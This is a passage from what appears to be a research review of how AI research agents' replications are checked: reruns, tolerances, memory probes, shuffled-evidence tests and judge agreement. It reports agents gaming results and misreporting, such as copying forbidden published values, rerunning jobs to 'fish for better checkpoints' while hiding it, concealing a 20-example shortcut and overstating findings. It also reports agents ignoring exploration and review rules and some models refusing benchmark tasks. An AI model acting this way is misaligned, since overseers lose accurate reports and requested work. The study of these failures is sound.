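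2. **Restore the environment.** It reinstalls the software packages and reloads the models and data (RP2).
3. **Repeat the study.** A fresh session of the same model gets the plan and code but not the report. It carries out the experiment and writes a report of its own.
4. **Compare the reports.** Another agent checks the new report against the original (DE1 to DE3).

| Item | Statement to check |
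|---|---|
| C1 | The block runs without an error |
| C2 | The block correctly carries out the computation described, including its formulas, patching and data handling |
| C3 | The block repeats another block's computation and adds nothing new |
| C4 | The block doesn't contribute to the project's goal |
| RP1 | The plan and walkthrough contain every step needed to reconstruct the experiment |
| RP2 | The packages, models and data load without unresolved problems |
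| RP3 | The repeated results are stable over several runs |
| RP4 | If there is a demo, it works without hidden materials and shows the claimed result |
| DE1 | The new results are within 5% of the originals |
| DE2 | The new conclusions are consistent with the originals |
| DE3 | The new report contains nothing that the original lacks or doesn't support |

C3 and C4 describe faults, so a block passes each one when its statement is false. DE3 guards against invented findings, but it could also penalise a new report for mentioning a limitation that the first agent left out.

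More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and projects failed the code checks 60% of the time on average. These figures overstate how many results are wrong. A notebook keeps an agent's failed attempts, so a block that crashed can count against the project even if the agent fixed the error in the next block. The team also counted an item as failed if it failed in just one of three evaluations, which raises the rates further. C3, the check for redundant code, is also subjective. When an agent pasted the same block several times to run it on different inputs, MechEvalAgent marked the code as redundant, but the human experts didn't.

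The evaluator can also spoil the rerun. Bai and colleagues told their evaluator to copy the code exactly, but it sometimes ran only selected functions or silently changed the copy. A tester should compare the copy with the original before attributing a mismatch to the research agent.

### Why the fresh session can't see the report

Bai and colleagues withhold the report from the agent rerunning the experiment, because an agent that had read it could copy its conclusions whatever its own results were, or work backwards from the reported findings. For example, if a report claims that a "John and Mary" circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference and the rerun gives 40%, an agent that knows the target might keep changing how it knocks out the other heads until it gets 87%. Withholding the report also tests whether the plan and code are enough to repeat the work, as they should be.

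This makes DE2 a useful check on overclaiming. If the fresh session reran the "John and Mary" experiment and got −4.2% again, the result would pass DE1. But the session would have to interpret the number without seeing that the first agent had written "strongly supports". If it concluded that the circuit had failed, the two reports would disagree and DE2 would expose the problem.

The session isn't completely blind, however, because the plan still states the hypothesis. A notebook also normally shows the old results next to the code, so a tester should clear those results first. The session uses the same model as the original run, which may have memorized the same papers and may misread a number in the same way. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent researchers.

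### The acronym circuit

The agent on the acronym task had reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it used only the first 20 examples. The fresh session followed the instructions and used the full dataset. It identified an overlapping circuit but got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluations. As a share of the original value, the change is

(0.72 − 0.66)/0.66 = 9.1%,

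which is well over the 5% limit in DE1.

Running the agent's code unchanged should have given 0.66 again, because it would have used the same 20 examples. The fresh session exposed the fault by doing the calculation as the instructions described it.

Luck also played a part. If the metric is an ordinary correlation with one data point per example, 20 examples give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85. If the correlation over the full dataset is 0.72, a random set of 20 examples would come close enough to pass DE1 about a quarter of the time, and in those cases the same undisclosed shortcut would have gone unnoticed.

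### Setting the tolerance

How close two results should be depends on what changed between the runs. If the code, data and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) are the same, the results should match almost exactly, and even a 1% difference needs an explanation. If the second run uses different examples, a much larger difference may be due to chance. A tolerance wide enough to allow for the noise in 20 examples would have accepted 0.72 as a match for 0.66 and missed the shortcut. An evaluator should therefore do an exact rerun with a very tight tolerance and an independent reconstruction with a wider one.

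For the wider tolerance, the tester can run the experiment several times and measure how much the result varies. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler features. He scored the same autoencoder five times with different seeds, so all the variation came from the scoring. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be chance is

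2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*.

The √2 accounts for the noise in both runs. The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 for a 95% test because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*.

| What the score measures | Average | *s* | Smallest reliable difference | 5% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well five features can classify text | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| Whether changing features changes the model's answer about an attribute | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |
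| Whether removing 50 features disrupts one category and spares the others | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.005 |

A 5% tolerance is too loose for the first score, because two results could differ by 0.03, many times the usual variation, and still count as a match. It is too tight for the third score, where a sound rerun would fail about seven times in eight if the noise follows a normal distribution.

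Relative changes can also be misleading when the original value is near zero. If a rerun of the "John and Mary" circuit gave −3.9% instead of −4.2%, the relative change would be 7% and the result would fail DE1, although either result would mean that the circuit doesn't work. A limit in percentage points would avoid this.

Circuits, as well as scores, can change between runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that when circuit searches were repeated on randomly resampled data, the connections shared by two circuits made up, on average, 56% of all the connections found in either one. At that rate, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that prompts with different templates also tend to activate different circuits. An evaluator who reruns a search on new sentences should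 therefore expect a somewhat different list of heads.

Rerunning the whole agent adds more variation, because it may choose another analysis or read the same numbers differently. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed identical samples of simulated financial data three times and gave a yes-or-no conclusion each time. On samples with no real effect, all three conclusions matched for 80% of samples with Opus, 85% with Sol, 70% with Terra and 45% with Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model. A single repeat by a fresh session is therefore a noisy test of the original agent's work. The agents' own confidence doesn't help much either. When Nadgir and colleagues had five agents repeat their reproduction tasks, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better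 than chance.

The choice of tolerance can decide a large share of the verdicts. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The agents succeeded in 73 of the 400 attempts. In another 76, they ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses came from agent errors rather than random seeds or different hardware, because no human reproduced the papers on the same machines.

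The agent shouldn't choose the tolerance, because an agent that sets it after seeing the result can always pass. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), the researchers set each tolerance themselves, sometimes based on the size of the errors in the original paper, and ignored any the agent had recorded.

### Evaluators that can't run the code

Bai and colleagues measured how much running the code contributes by testing two weaker evaluators. One read only the final report, and the other had the full record, including the code, but couldn't run it. Average agreement with the human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%, and both evaluators marked too many items as failed.

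Flipping a coin would match the experts on about half of all pass-or-fail items, so 45% agreement suggests a consistent lean towards "fail". This is partly because of how the items are worded. A block passes C1 only if it runs, and a finding counts as generalisable only if the evaluator verifies it on at least one new example. An evaluator that can't run code can't confirm either, so "fail" is the natural choice if it has to pick one. The experts had run the code themselves. Adding a "can't tell" option would show how much of the disagreement comes from missing evidence and how much from poor judgement.

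The comparison is good evidence that an evaluator must run the code to judge whether it works, but much weaker evidence that running the code helps catch unsupported conclusions. The full version of MechEvalAgent checks consistency only by reading, which is how it found the contradiction between −4.2% and "strongly supports", so the team left the consistency items out of the no-execution test. The report-only evaluator did judge them, but it also lacked the code and the plan, so its mistakes can't be attributed solely to not running the code.

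Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the expert who judged the acronym project found nothing wrong. A stronger test would plant known faults in sound projects. Some faults would be visible in the code, such as a wrong formula, and others would appear only when the code runs, such as a missing file. The tester could then count how many faults of each kind each evaluator found.

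### Scoring only what a replay produces

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) bases the whole score on the rerun. The company UniPat AI built this benchmark, which is separate from OpenAI's PaperBench. It has 93 tasks from 12 research areas, including antennas, optical devices, chemistry, biology and robotics. For each task, the agent gets a published paper, a description of the experiment to reproduce and the specialist software it needs. The agent can see the paper's results, but not the marking scheme or the tolerances.

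The agent submits a package of code with a single script that runs everything. The evaluator deletes all the saved outputs, restores the package on a clean system without internet access, and runs the script. Only files that this run creates count as evidence, so the agent can't get credit for a number it typed into its report or a results file left over from an earlier attempt.

A domain expert first carried out each experiment to make sure it was possible, then wrote the marking scheme. There are 3,168 criteria in total, in three groups: modelling (whether the agent set up the right system), execution (whether the calculations ran properly) and validation (whether the results support the paper's claim). Automatic checks cover criteria such as units and numerical limits, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the rest. The score for a task is Σ*wᵢsᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is the score on one criterion, *wᵢ* is its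 weight, and the weights add up to 1. A task counts as fully reproduced if the score is above 90%.

| Model | Average score | Tasks fully reproduced (of 93) | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 13 | 73% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58% | 12 | 71% | 70% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 11 | 72% | 69% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 9 | 70% | 71% | 45% |
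| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 7 | 67% | 67% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 7 | 62% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47% | 5 | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 7 | 60% | 58% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 7 | 51% | 52% | 37% |
| HY3 | 28% | 2 | 37% | 41% | 20% |

Small differences between models in this table mean little, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own work and GPT-6 Astra's, and the two Fable models refused 11 and 13 tasks, which the benchmark filled in with Opus 5's work. But validation was the weakest part for every model, and there were 71 tasks that no model fully reproduced. Even when an agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, it fully reproduced the result only 17% of the time.

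Many of the failures came from wrong settings, a wrongly built model or mistakes in extracting the results. One task was to simulate eight antennas inside a smartphone. GPT-6 Astra's simulation ran on replay and met some of the targets, but the agent had entered a critical length as a parameter without using it in the antenna model, so the replay reproduced results for the wrong antenna. On another task, about a device that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation.

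In other cases there was no trustworthy evidence to judge. Some agents relied on cached results, used information about the test that they shouldn't have had, or stopped before submitting anything the evaluator could score. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, a Chinese news article about the benchmark, reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected the direction of an antenna's port after its last full run and never ran the corrected version from start to finish. A replay can show whether a late change like this works, which saved results can't.

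Replays can take a long time. On the 12 tasks that UniPat AI has published, the time limits for replay and grading range from 5 to 73 hours. Salunkhe and colleagues chose a faster method for *RECLAIM*. The evaluator traces each number to the logs and recalculates scores from saved outputs, without repeating the experiment. This can catch a wrong formula or a number copied from the paper, but it can't show that the code would produce the same outputs again.

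### When faulty code gives stable results

A rerun repeats any mistake in the code. Each time, the smartphone simulation will leave out the critical length, and the list-checking validation code that Tan described will approve every listed component. The validation code would pass C1 because it runs and RP3 because its results never change. Only C2, which requires the evaluator to understand what the code is supposed to compute, addresses the fault directly.

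The agent in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) has to do more than run the authors' code. Authors tell it which code to examine, but it still has to check that the code performs the computation described in the paper.

Even a correct implementation can produce a stable number that measures the wrong thing. Chanin found that one score for sparse autoencoders varied by only about 3% between seeds but got worse as the autoencoder trained. It would have ranked an untrained autoencoder above a trained one, and rerunning it would have given the same wrong ranking. To test whether such scores track quality, he applied several of them to artificial data whose true features he knew, and included autoencoders with random weights for comparison.

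An evaluator can do the same with an agent's code by running it on a different input instead of the same one. In Tan's example, the evaluator could replace the agent's chosen components with random ones from the same list. Those would pass the validation code too, which would show that the code had never tested the hypothesis.

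## Finding out whether the conclusion came from memory

An agent can write correct code, get stable results and draw a conclusion that those results support, and still have known the answer before it started. Suppose the agent remembers that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) copies "Mary" to the output. It patches that head first, sees the logit difference fall and reports that the head is a name mover. The evidence is real, and a rerun will confirm it. But the agent didn't have to search the other 143 heads, whereas in an unfamiliar network it would have to search for the right one.

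An agent can reasonably draw on memory, as human researchers draw on what they have read, if it then tests the remembered result properly. But testers set replication tasks partly to predict how an agent will do on unanswered questions, and a score that depends on remembered answers predicts this poorly. An agent with an answer in mind can also pick thresholds and examples that agree with it, or stop as soon as a result looks right.

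The research record rarely shows whether the conclusion came from memory, because the agent doesn't have to mention what it remembered, so the tester has to experiment on the agent itself.

### Asking the model what it remembers

The easiest test is a recall probe, in which evaluators ask the model for the published finding without letting it run anything. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to list the components of the "John and Mary" circuit and say what each one does. The excerpt they print names 17 different heads by layer and number, and 16 of these belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues published. Seventeen heads picked at random from the network's 144 would include about three from that circuit (17 × 26/144 ≈ 3.1). Claude also sorted the heads into the right classes with few mistakes, though it listed head 2.2 as both a duplicate token head and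 a previous token head.

Claude gave little sign of this knowledge while it worked. It never said it recognised the circuit, and most of its descriptions of the heads did not use the original paper's vocabulary. The clearest sign was that it described head 9.9 as following a "name mover" pattern in a simpler version of the system, where it got a fixed set of results and could not run more experiments. Neither version matched the published account perfectly, although Claude could recite most of it.

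A positive probe shows that the model can recall the finding, but not that the agent used the memory during the task. A negative probe doesn't rule out recall, because different wording might have drawn the answer out. The model may also be able to guess the finding without remembering it. Claude did not recognise the published circuit for keeping track of objects in boxes, yet it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have documented only a few such behaviours, which leaves few plausible hypotheses to choose from. A tester could measure the effect of guessing by asking the same question about an unpublished circuit.

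The probe is easier to score when the finding is a number. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reanalyse data for 180 published studies. They expressed each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If one group averages 55 and the other 50, with a standard deviation of 10, *d* is 0.5. In a separate memory test, they gave the model each paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published *d*.

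Lucky guesses will cause some of these flags. If published effects were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that answered 0.5 every time would be flagged on 10% of the studies. The probe can also miss results that the model does remember. Many papers report a different statistic, such as *t*, which converts to an effect size by the usual formula *d* = 2*t*/√*f*, where *f* is the degrees of freedom. A model that remembered a *t* of 2.5 with 98 degrees of freedom would have to convert it to a *d* of 0.51 for the probe to detect the memory.

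A bigger weakness is that an agent can benefit from remembering much less than the exact number. A model that remembered only the direction of an effect could reach the original conclusion without the memory test detecting it. In the main analysis, Claude reached the original study's conclusion for 80% of the 169 studies that produced a usable estimate, but came within 0.05 of the original effect for only 24%. Holtdirk and colleagues found no sign of direct copying in the agents' reasoning, but they acknowledge that having seen a study in training could still help a model write suitable code.

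Another comparison gives better evidence that the agents didn't copy numbers. In the main analysis, the agent had the full paper, including the results, but was told to calculate the statistic itself. When it had only the abstract, it still came within 0.05 of the original effect for 22% of studies. An agent that copied published values should have done far better with the full paper. The comparison can't rule out that the agent remembered the direction of the effect, though, because the claim in the brief already included it.

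### Taking away the tools

A no-computation baseline is the score an agent gets on the same tasks when it must answer without running code. It covers the whole benchmark and counts answers the model can guess as well as those it remembers.

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this baseline for astrophysics tasks in *ReplicationBench*. They chose 20 peer-reviewed papers whose main results a researcher could recompute within six hours on an ordinary workstation with one graphics processor. They divided the papers into 111 tasks, most written by an author of the original paper. One easy task is to count how many stars in a catalogue from the Gaia space telescope meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). One of the hardest is to rebuild a method for calculating gravitational forces between particles and measure its error, which might take an expert weeks.

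The agent gets the paper, the data and detailed instructions. Ye and colleagues removed the paper's figures and masked any value in its text that would give away an answer. The agent has up to six hours to submit its numbers. Each number must fall within a tolerance the paper's authors set, and a task with several numbers counts only if all of them are right. The score is the average over the 20 papers.

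For the baseline, the model had no tools for running code and had to submit its best guess for every task. It was tested with and without extended reasoning, and the table gives the higher result.

| Model | Score with code | Score without code | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.1% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 5.4% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 8.1% | 43% |
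| GPT-5 | 18% | 2.5% | 14% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern because every baseline is below 9%. That conclusion is too reassuring for the weaker models, since o3 and o4-mini would have earned more than half of their scores by guessing alone. Subtracting the baselines would also move GPT-5 from fourth place to second. These models are all old, but the comparison would be just as useful for new ones.

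The subtraction is only approximate. An agent may have calculated an answer that it could also have guessed, so the difference may understate how much computing contributed. But a partial memory can also help an agent with tools in ways the baseline doesn't measure. If two versions of an analysis give 2.2 and 2.7, an agent might submit 2.7 because that number looks familiar. Ye and colleagues warn that the baseline is not an upper limit on contamination.

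Ye and colleagues also tested agents on unmasked papers, which still contained the answers. Some agents scored at least 15 to 20 percentage points higher because they copied the published values, although the instructions forbade it. They often did so after several failed attempts at the calculation. In early runs, experts had also caught agents submitting "best-guess fallback" answers when their code didn't work. With better prompts and masking, the team saw no such guessing in the final runs.

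A baseline in which the same model answers without running experiments would show how much of the best FIRE-Bench average on long inputs, 91.7, an agent could get from memory and guesswork. If the model scored 85 this way, its experiments would have added little. When the brief states the hypothesis, the tester has to score the baseline on details the brief leaves out, such as which heads belong to the circuit or how large an effect is.

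### Corrupting the evidence

When an agent has both memories and evidence, recall probes and no-computation baselines can't show whether it uses the evidence. Haklay and colleagues tested this by gradually making the evidence worse. If the agent's answers came from memory, bad data should barely affect them.

They took the output of each tool the agent used, such as the weights that a head gives to different words, and shuffled its values. They then mixed the true and shuffled versions:

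result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

The agent sees the true result when α is 0 and only shuffled values when α is 1. The experiment used the "John and Mary" task, with three runs at each α value of 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and measured how often the agent's description of a head matched the published one.

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially above that. Since Claude could recite most of the circuit, an agent that relied only on memory should have kept its accuracy at α = 1. The fall shows that the agent was using its evidence, but memory may still have played a part, because a clear experimental result could have reminded the model of the published label.

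Haklay and colleagues give two explanations for the flat part of the curve. The model may have used memory when the evidence became unreliable, or it may have detected the true pattern despite the noise. The second explanation is plausible. For example, a head might put 80% of its weight on "Mary" and 5% on each of four other words. If each sentence gets its own shuffle, the false values land on different words each time and tend to average out, while the true pattern stays in place.

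| α | Average weight on "Mary" | Average weight on each other word | Gap divided by its standard error, with ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 38% | 15.5% | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 17% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 26% | 18.5% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The agent started with results from ten sentences. In this invented case, ten sentences are enough to pick out "Mary" fairly reliably at α = 0.7 but not at 0.9. The real agent's accuracy fell at roughly the same point, and it would not have needed memory to do well where its accuracy stayed flat. Real heads are messier than the example, and the agent could run further experiments, so the example doesn't rule memory out.

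Running the same noise test on an unpublished circuit would help decide between the two explanations. If accuracy stayed flat up to about the same level of noise, an agent would not need memory to produce the curve. If accuracy fell as soon as the noise began, memory would be the better explanation for the result on the famous circuit.

### Changing the right answer

An agent that ignores noisy evidence may be behaving sensibly, because the evidence is unclear. A sharper test is to give the agent clear evidence that conflicts with what it remembers. For a circuit, the tester can create this conflict by rearranging the attention heads within a layer.

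A layer of GPT-2 small adds up the contributions of its twelve heads:

layer output = *o*₀ + *o*₁ + … + *o*₁₁ (plus a constant),

where *o*₀ is the contribution of head 0, and so on. The order of the terms makes no difference to the sum. If the tester moves all of a head's weights together to a new position in the same layer, the head does exactly what it did before under a different number. The model gives the same predictions, apart from tiny rounding differences. Moving a head to another layer would not work, because each layer depends on the output of the ones before it.

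Suppose the tester moves every head in layers 9 and 10 forward by four places, going back to 0 after 11. The three published name movers then have new numbers.

| Published name mover | New number | Head that now has the old number |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 9.1 | Formerly 9.5 |
| 9.6 | 9.10 | Formerly 9.2 |
| 10.0 | 10.4 | Formerly 10.8 |

None of the heads in the last column belongs to the published circuit. If the agent reports 9.9 as a name mover, it has probably repeated the paper, and if it reports 9.1, it found the head by experiment. The size of the shift matters because a shift of three places would move head 9.6 to 9.9, and an agent that recited the published number would be right by accident.

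The agent must also use the rearranged network. If it downloads the standard GPT-2 small instead, it could find 9.9 through a sound experiment on the wrong model. The tester should supply the weights and check which ones the code loaded.

This test detects remembered numbers but not a remembered mechanism. An agent that knows that the circuit has a few name mover heads in its late layers can search those layers for them, and will get the new numbers right with much less exploration than an agent without that knowledge. To test for knowledge of the mechanism, the tester needs a network that solves the task in another way.

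For findings that come from a dataset, a tester could swap the treatment and control labels throughout, which reverses every difference between the groups. A published effect of *d* = 0.4 should then come out as −0.4. An agent that still reports a positive effect has either ignored the data or decided that the labels were wrong and switched them back. Switching them back is reasonable if the agent says so in its report.

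### Telling memory from deference

Running the same task with opposite hypotheses can expose an agent that trusts the brief, but it can't show whether a correct conclusion came from memory or from the results. To find that out, the tester can repeat the comparison with a finding that the model can't have seen.

| What the verdict depends on | Famous finding, true hypothesis | Famous finding, altered hypothesis | Unseen finding, true hypothesis | Unseen finding, altered hypothesis |
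|---|---|---|---|---|
| The results | Confirms | Rejects | Confirms | Rejects |
| The brief | Confirms | Confirms | Confirms | Confirms |
| Memory | Confirms | Rejects | Nothing to recall | Nothing to recall |

When an agent confirms a true hypothesis, we learn very little, because it may have done so for any of these reasons. The altered hypotheses are much more informative. Suppose an agent rejects the altered version in 17 of 20 runs on famous findings but in only 8 of 20 on unseen ones. It accepts a false hypothesis 60% of the time when it has nothing to remember, and much of its success on famous findings comes from familiarity. The gap is 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 72, so even a small test can detect an effect this large.

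This comparison works only if the famous and unseen findings are about equally difficult. The tester can check this by giving other runs a neutral question with no hypothesis, and by using several findings of each kind. New hand-built circuits, like those Shi and colleagues tested, could supply the unseen findings.

ReplicatorBench's failed replications distinguish an agent that follows the new data from one that remembers the original paper or trusts the claim in the brief. They can't distinguish the last two from each other, because the original paper reported a positive result and both agents will say that the claim holds.

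Holtdirk and colleagues tested a milder form of deference by changing the tone of the instructions. In one version they told the agent to work as a supportive reviewer who expected the claim to hold, and in another they told it to be sceptical. The share of studies in which the agent came within 0.05 of the original effect differed by only four percentage points between the two, which is good evidence that tone had little influence on the calculations. But the claim was the same in both versions, and an agent can calculate a number correctly and then misinterpret it, as the agent with the −4.2% circuit did.

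### Using findings the model has never seen

The surest way to rule out a remembered answer is to use a finding that wasn't public when the developers trained the model. Two evaluations from 2026 do this, but they involve much more than replication, since the agent must come up with its own ideas and decide how to test them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model after its initial training on text. The test compares that technique with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

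The evaluation measures how much of the human researchers' improvement the agent achieves:

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its method also slowed training. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that didn't come from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

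Both agents' reports made the work look better than it was. The agents had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. If ten runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best will be about 1.5 points above the average. The logs show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol's report left them out. Both reports also overstated how new their techniques were. The agents had no published answer to recall, so preventing recall doesn't stop agents from overstating their results.

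Before Epoch finished writing up the results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. This accidentally let Epoch compare models that knew the answer with models that didn't. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all, using a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the method, but its log shows that it searched the starting code for "SDPO", which Epoch takes as clear evidence that it knew the paper. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results.

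The search shows that logs can sometimes reveal that an agent relied on memory when its report doesn't. A tester can look for terms, settings or head numbers that appear in the agent's work before anything in the brief or the results could have suggested them. This works only if the agent leaves such clues, and Claude left hardly any on the "John and Mary" task.

None of the models that had memorised the paper matched SDPO's published performance, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains a bottleneck, as does thinking of one. They have tested only one innovation, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

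Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference but not yet made public. They call the method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper. An author of each paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. Each reviewer had spent months on the question and could judge the details far better than a typical referee.

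One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN, is receiving data unlike what it was built for. In both main runs the agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors, full internet access and $3,000 for calls to the model. The reviewers gave low scores.

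| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' initial hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them too quickly.

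The agents also departed from their instructions. After trial runs in which agents had settled on an approach too early, Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before starting to write, unless a separate reviewing agent approved an earlier start. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. It had intended to compare three methods but dropped two when the first showed some promise. Both agents ignored rules on how often to have their work reviewed. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Since there was no published paper to imitate, memory can't explain any of these departures.

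Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. If anything, the agents were quick to withdraw attractive claims when early results went against them. But their negative conclusions were too broad. The agent working on tables designed and tried six measures based on the model's internal activity. None helped, and it concluded that no such measure would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

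This looks very different from the inflated scores in InnovationEval, but differences between the two tests could explain that. InnovationEval gave agents a number to beat, so they could gain by rerunning the same method until they got a lucky result, while the shadow evaluations asked for a good paper. The main agents also used different models. In a further shadow run on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of the failures seen with Claude.

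Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they did the research. The scores were low enough that a modest bias probably would not have changed the verdict.

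A low score in either evaluation doesn't show that an agent's earlier replications came from memory. The agent may have failed because it chose a poor hypothesis or gave up too soon, and a replication task wouldn't test either of these in the same way. To isolate memory, a tester could get an unpublished finding from its authors and give the agent an ordinary replication brief with the hypothesis and suggested methods. The agent would then do the same sort of work as on the "John and Mary" task, but would have no published answer to recall.

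The tester would have to do this before the paper came out, and record when each model's training data ended. The SDPO paper dates from January 2026, and by October some of the models being tested had apparently memorised it.

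## Testing the evaluator

MechEvalAgent also runs on a language model, so it can fail sound work or pass bad work. The Chicago team listed how to evaluate the evaluators as an unsolved question in *MechEvalAgent*. Bai and colleagues later worked on this by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with those of human experts.

### Agreement with three experts

The experts were the three authors who judged the projects by hand, using the same checklist. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of verdicts for the replication tasks, and on 80.5% for both the open-ended tasks and the human-written repositories. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and reported 51 others that they had not.

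Most items pass, which makes high agreement easy to achieve. Bai and colleagues don't give the total number of verdicts, but about 500 would fit their average pass rates of 75–79%. With that total, the verdicts would divide like this:

| | Expert failed the item | Expert passed the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MechEvalAgent failed it** | 67 | 51 | 118 |
| **MechEvalAgent passed it** | 20 | 362 | 382 |
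| **Total** | 87 | 413 | 500 |

The two agree on 429 of 500 verdicts, or 85.8%. But an evaluator that passed every item without opening a file would agree with the experts on 413, or 82.6%, and would never catch a fault. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, is much lower:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.858 − 0.672)/(1 − 0.672) = 0.57.

Two other rates are easier to interpret. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures that experts found (67 of 87), and the experts had independently found 57% of the failures it reported (67 of 118).

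Agreement also varied between items. It was 90–100% for most of the consistency items, but 30–40% for C3, which concerns redundant code. On the replication tasks, it was 30% for GT3, which asks whether a new method also works on a similar task, because MechEvalAgent and the experts disagreed about what counts as a new method.

Only one expert judged each project, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed, which matters for deciding whether 86.4% is good. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared AI judges with people on several datasets. On one, people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.920, and the best AI judge reached only 0.753. On another, the kappa between people was only 0.562, and the best judge's 0.620 left little room for improvement.

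### Are the 51 extra issues real?

Some of the 51 issues are real problems, such as the undisclosed use of 20 examples in the acronym task, which the expert missed. Others are matters of taste, such as repeated code, which doesn't make a finding wrong. Agreement on C3, which covers repeated code, was 30–40%. That means six or seven disagreements in each of the three groups of ten projects, or 18 to 21 in all. If MechEvalAgent was the stricter judge in all of them, they would make up 35–41% of the issues.

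A few of MechEvalAgent's C3 verdicts were clearly wrong. Under the instructions, code that corrects an earlier error does not count as redundant, but MechEvalAgent sometimes failed such code even when it noted in its explanation that the code fixed an error.

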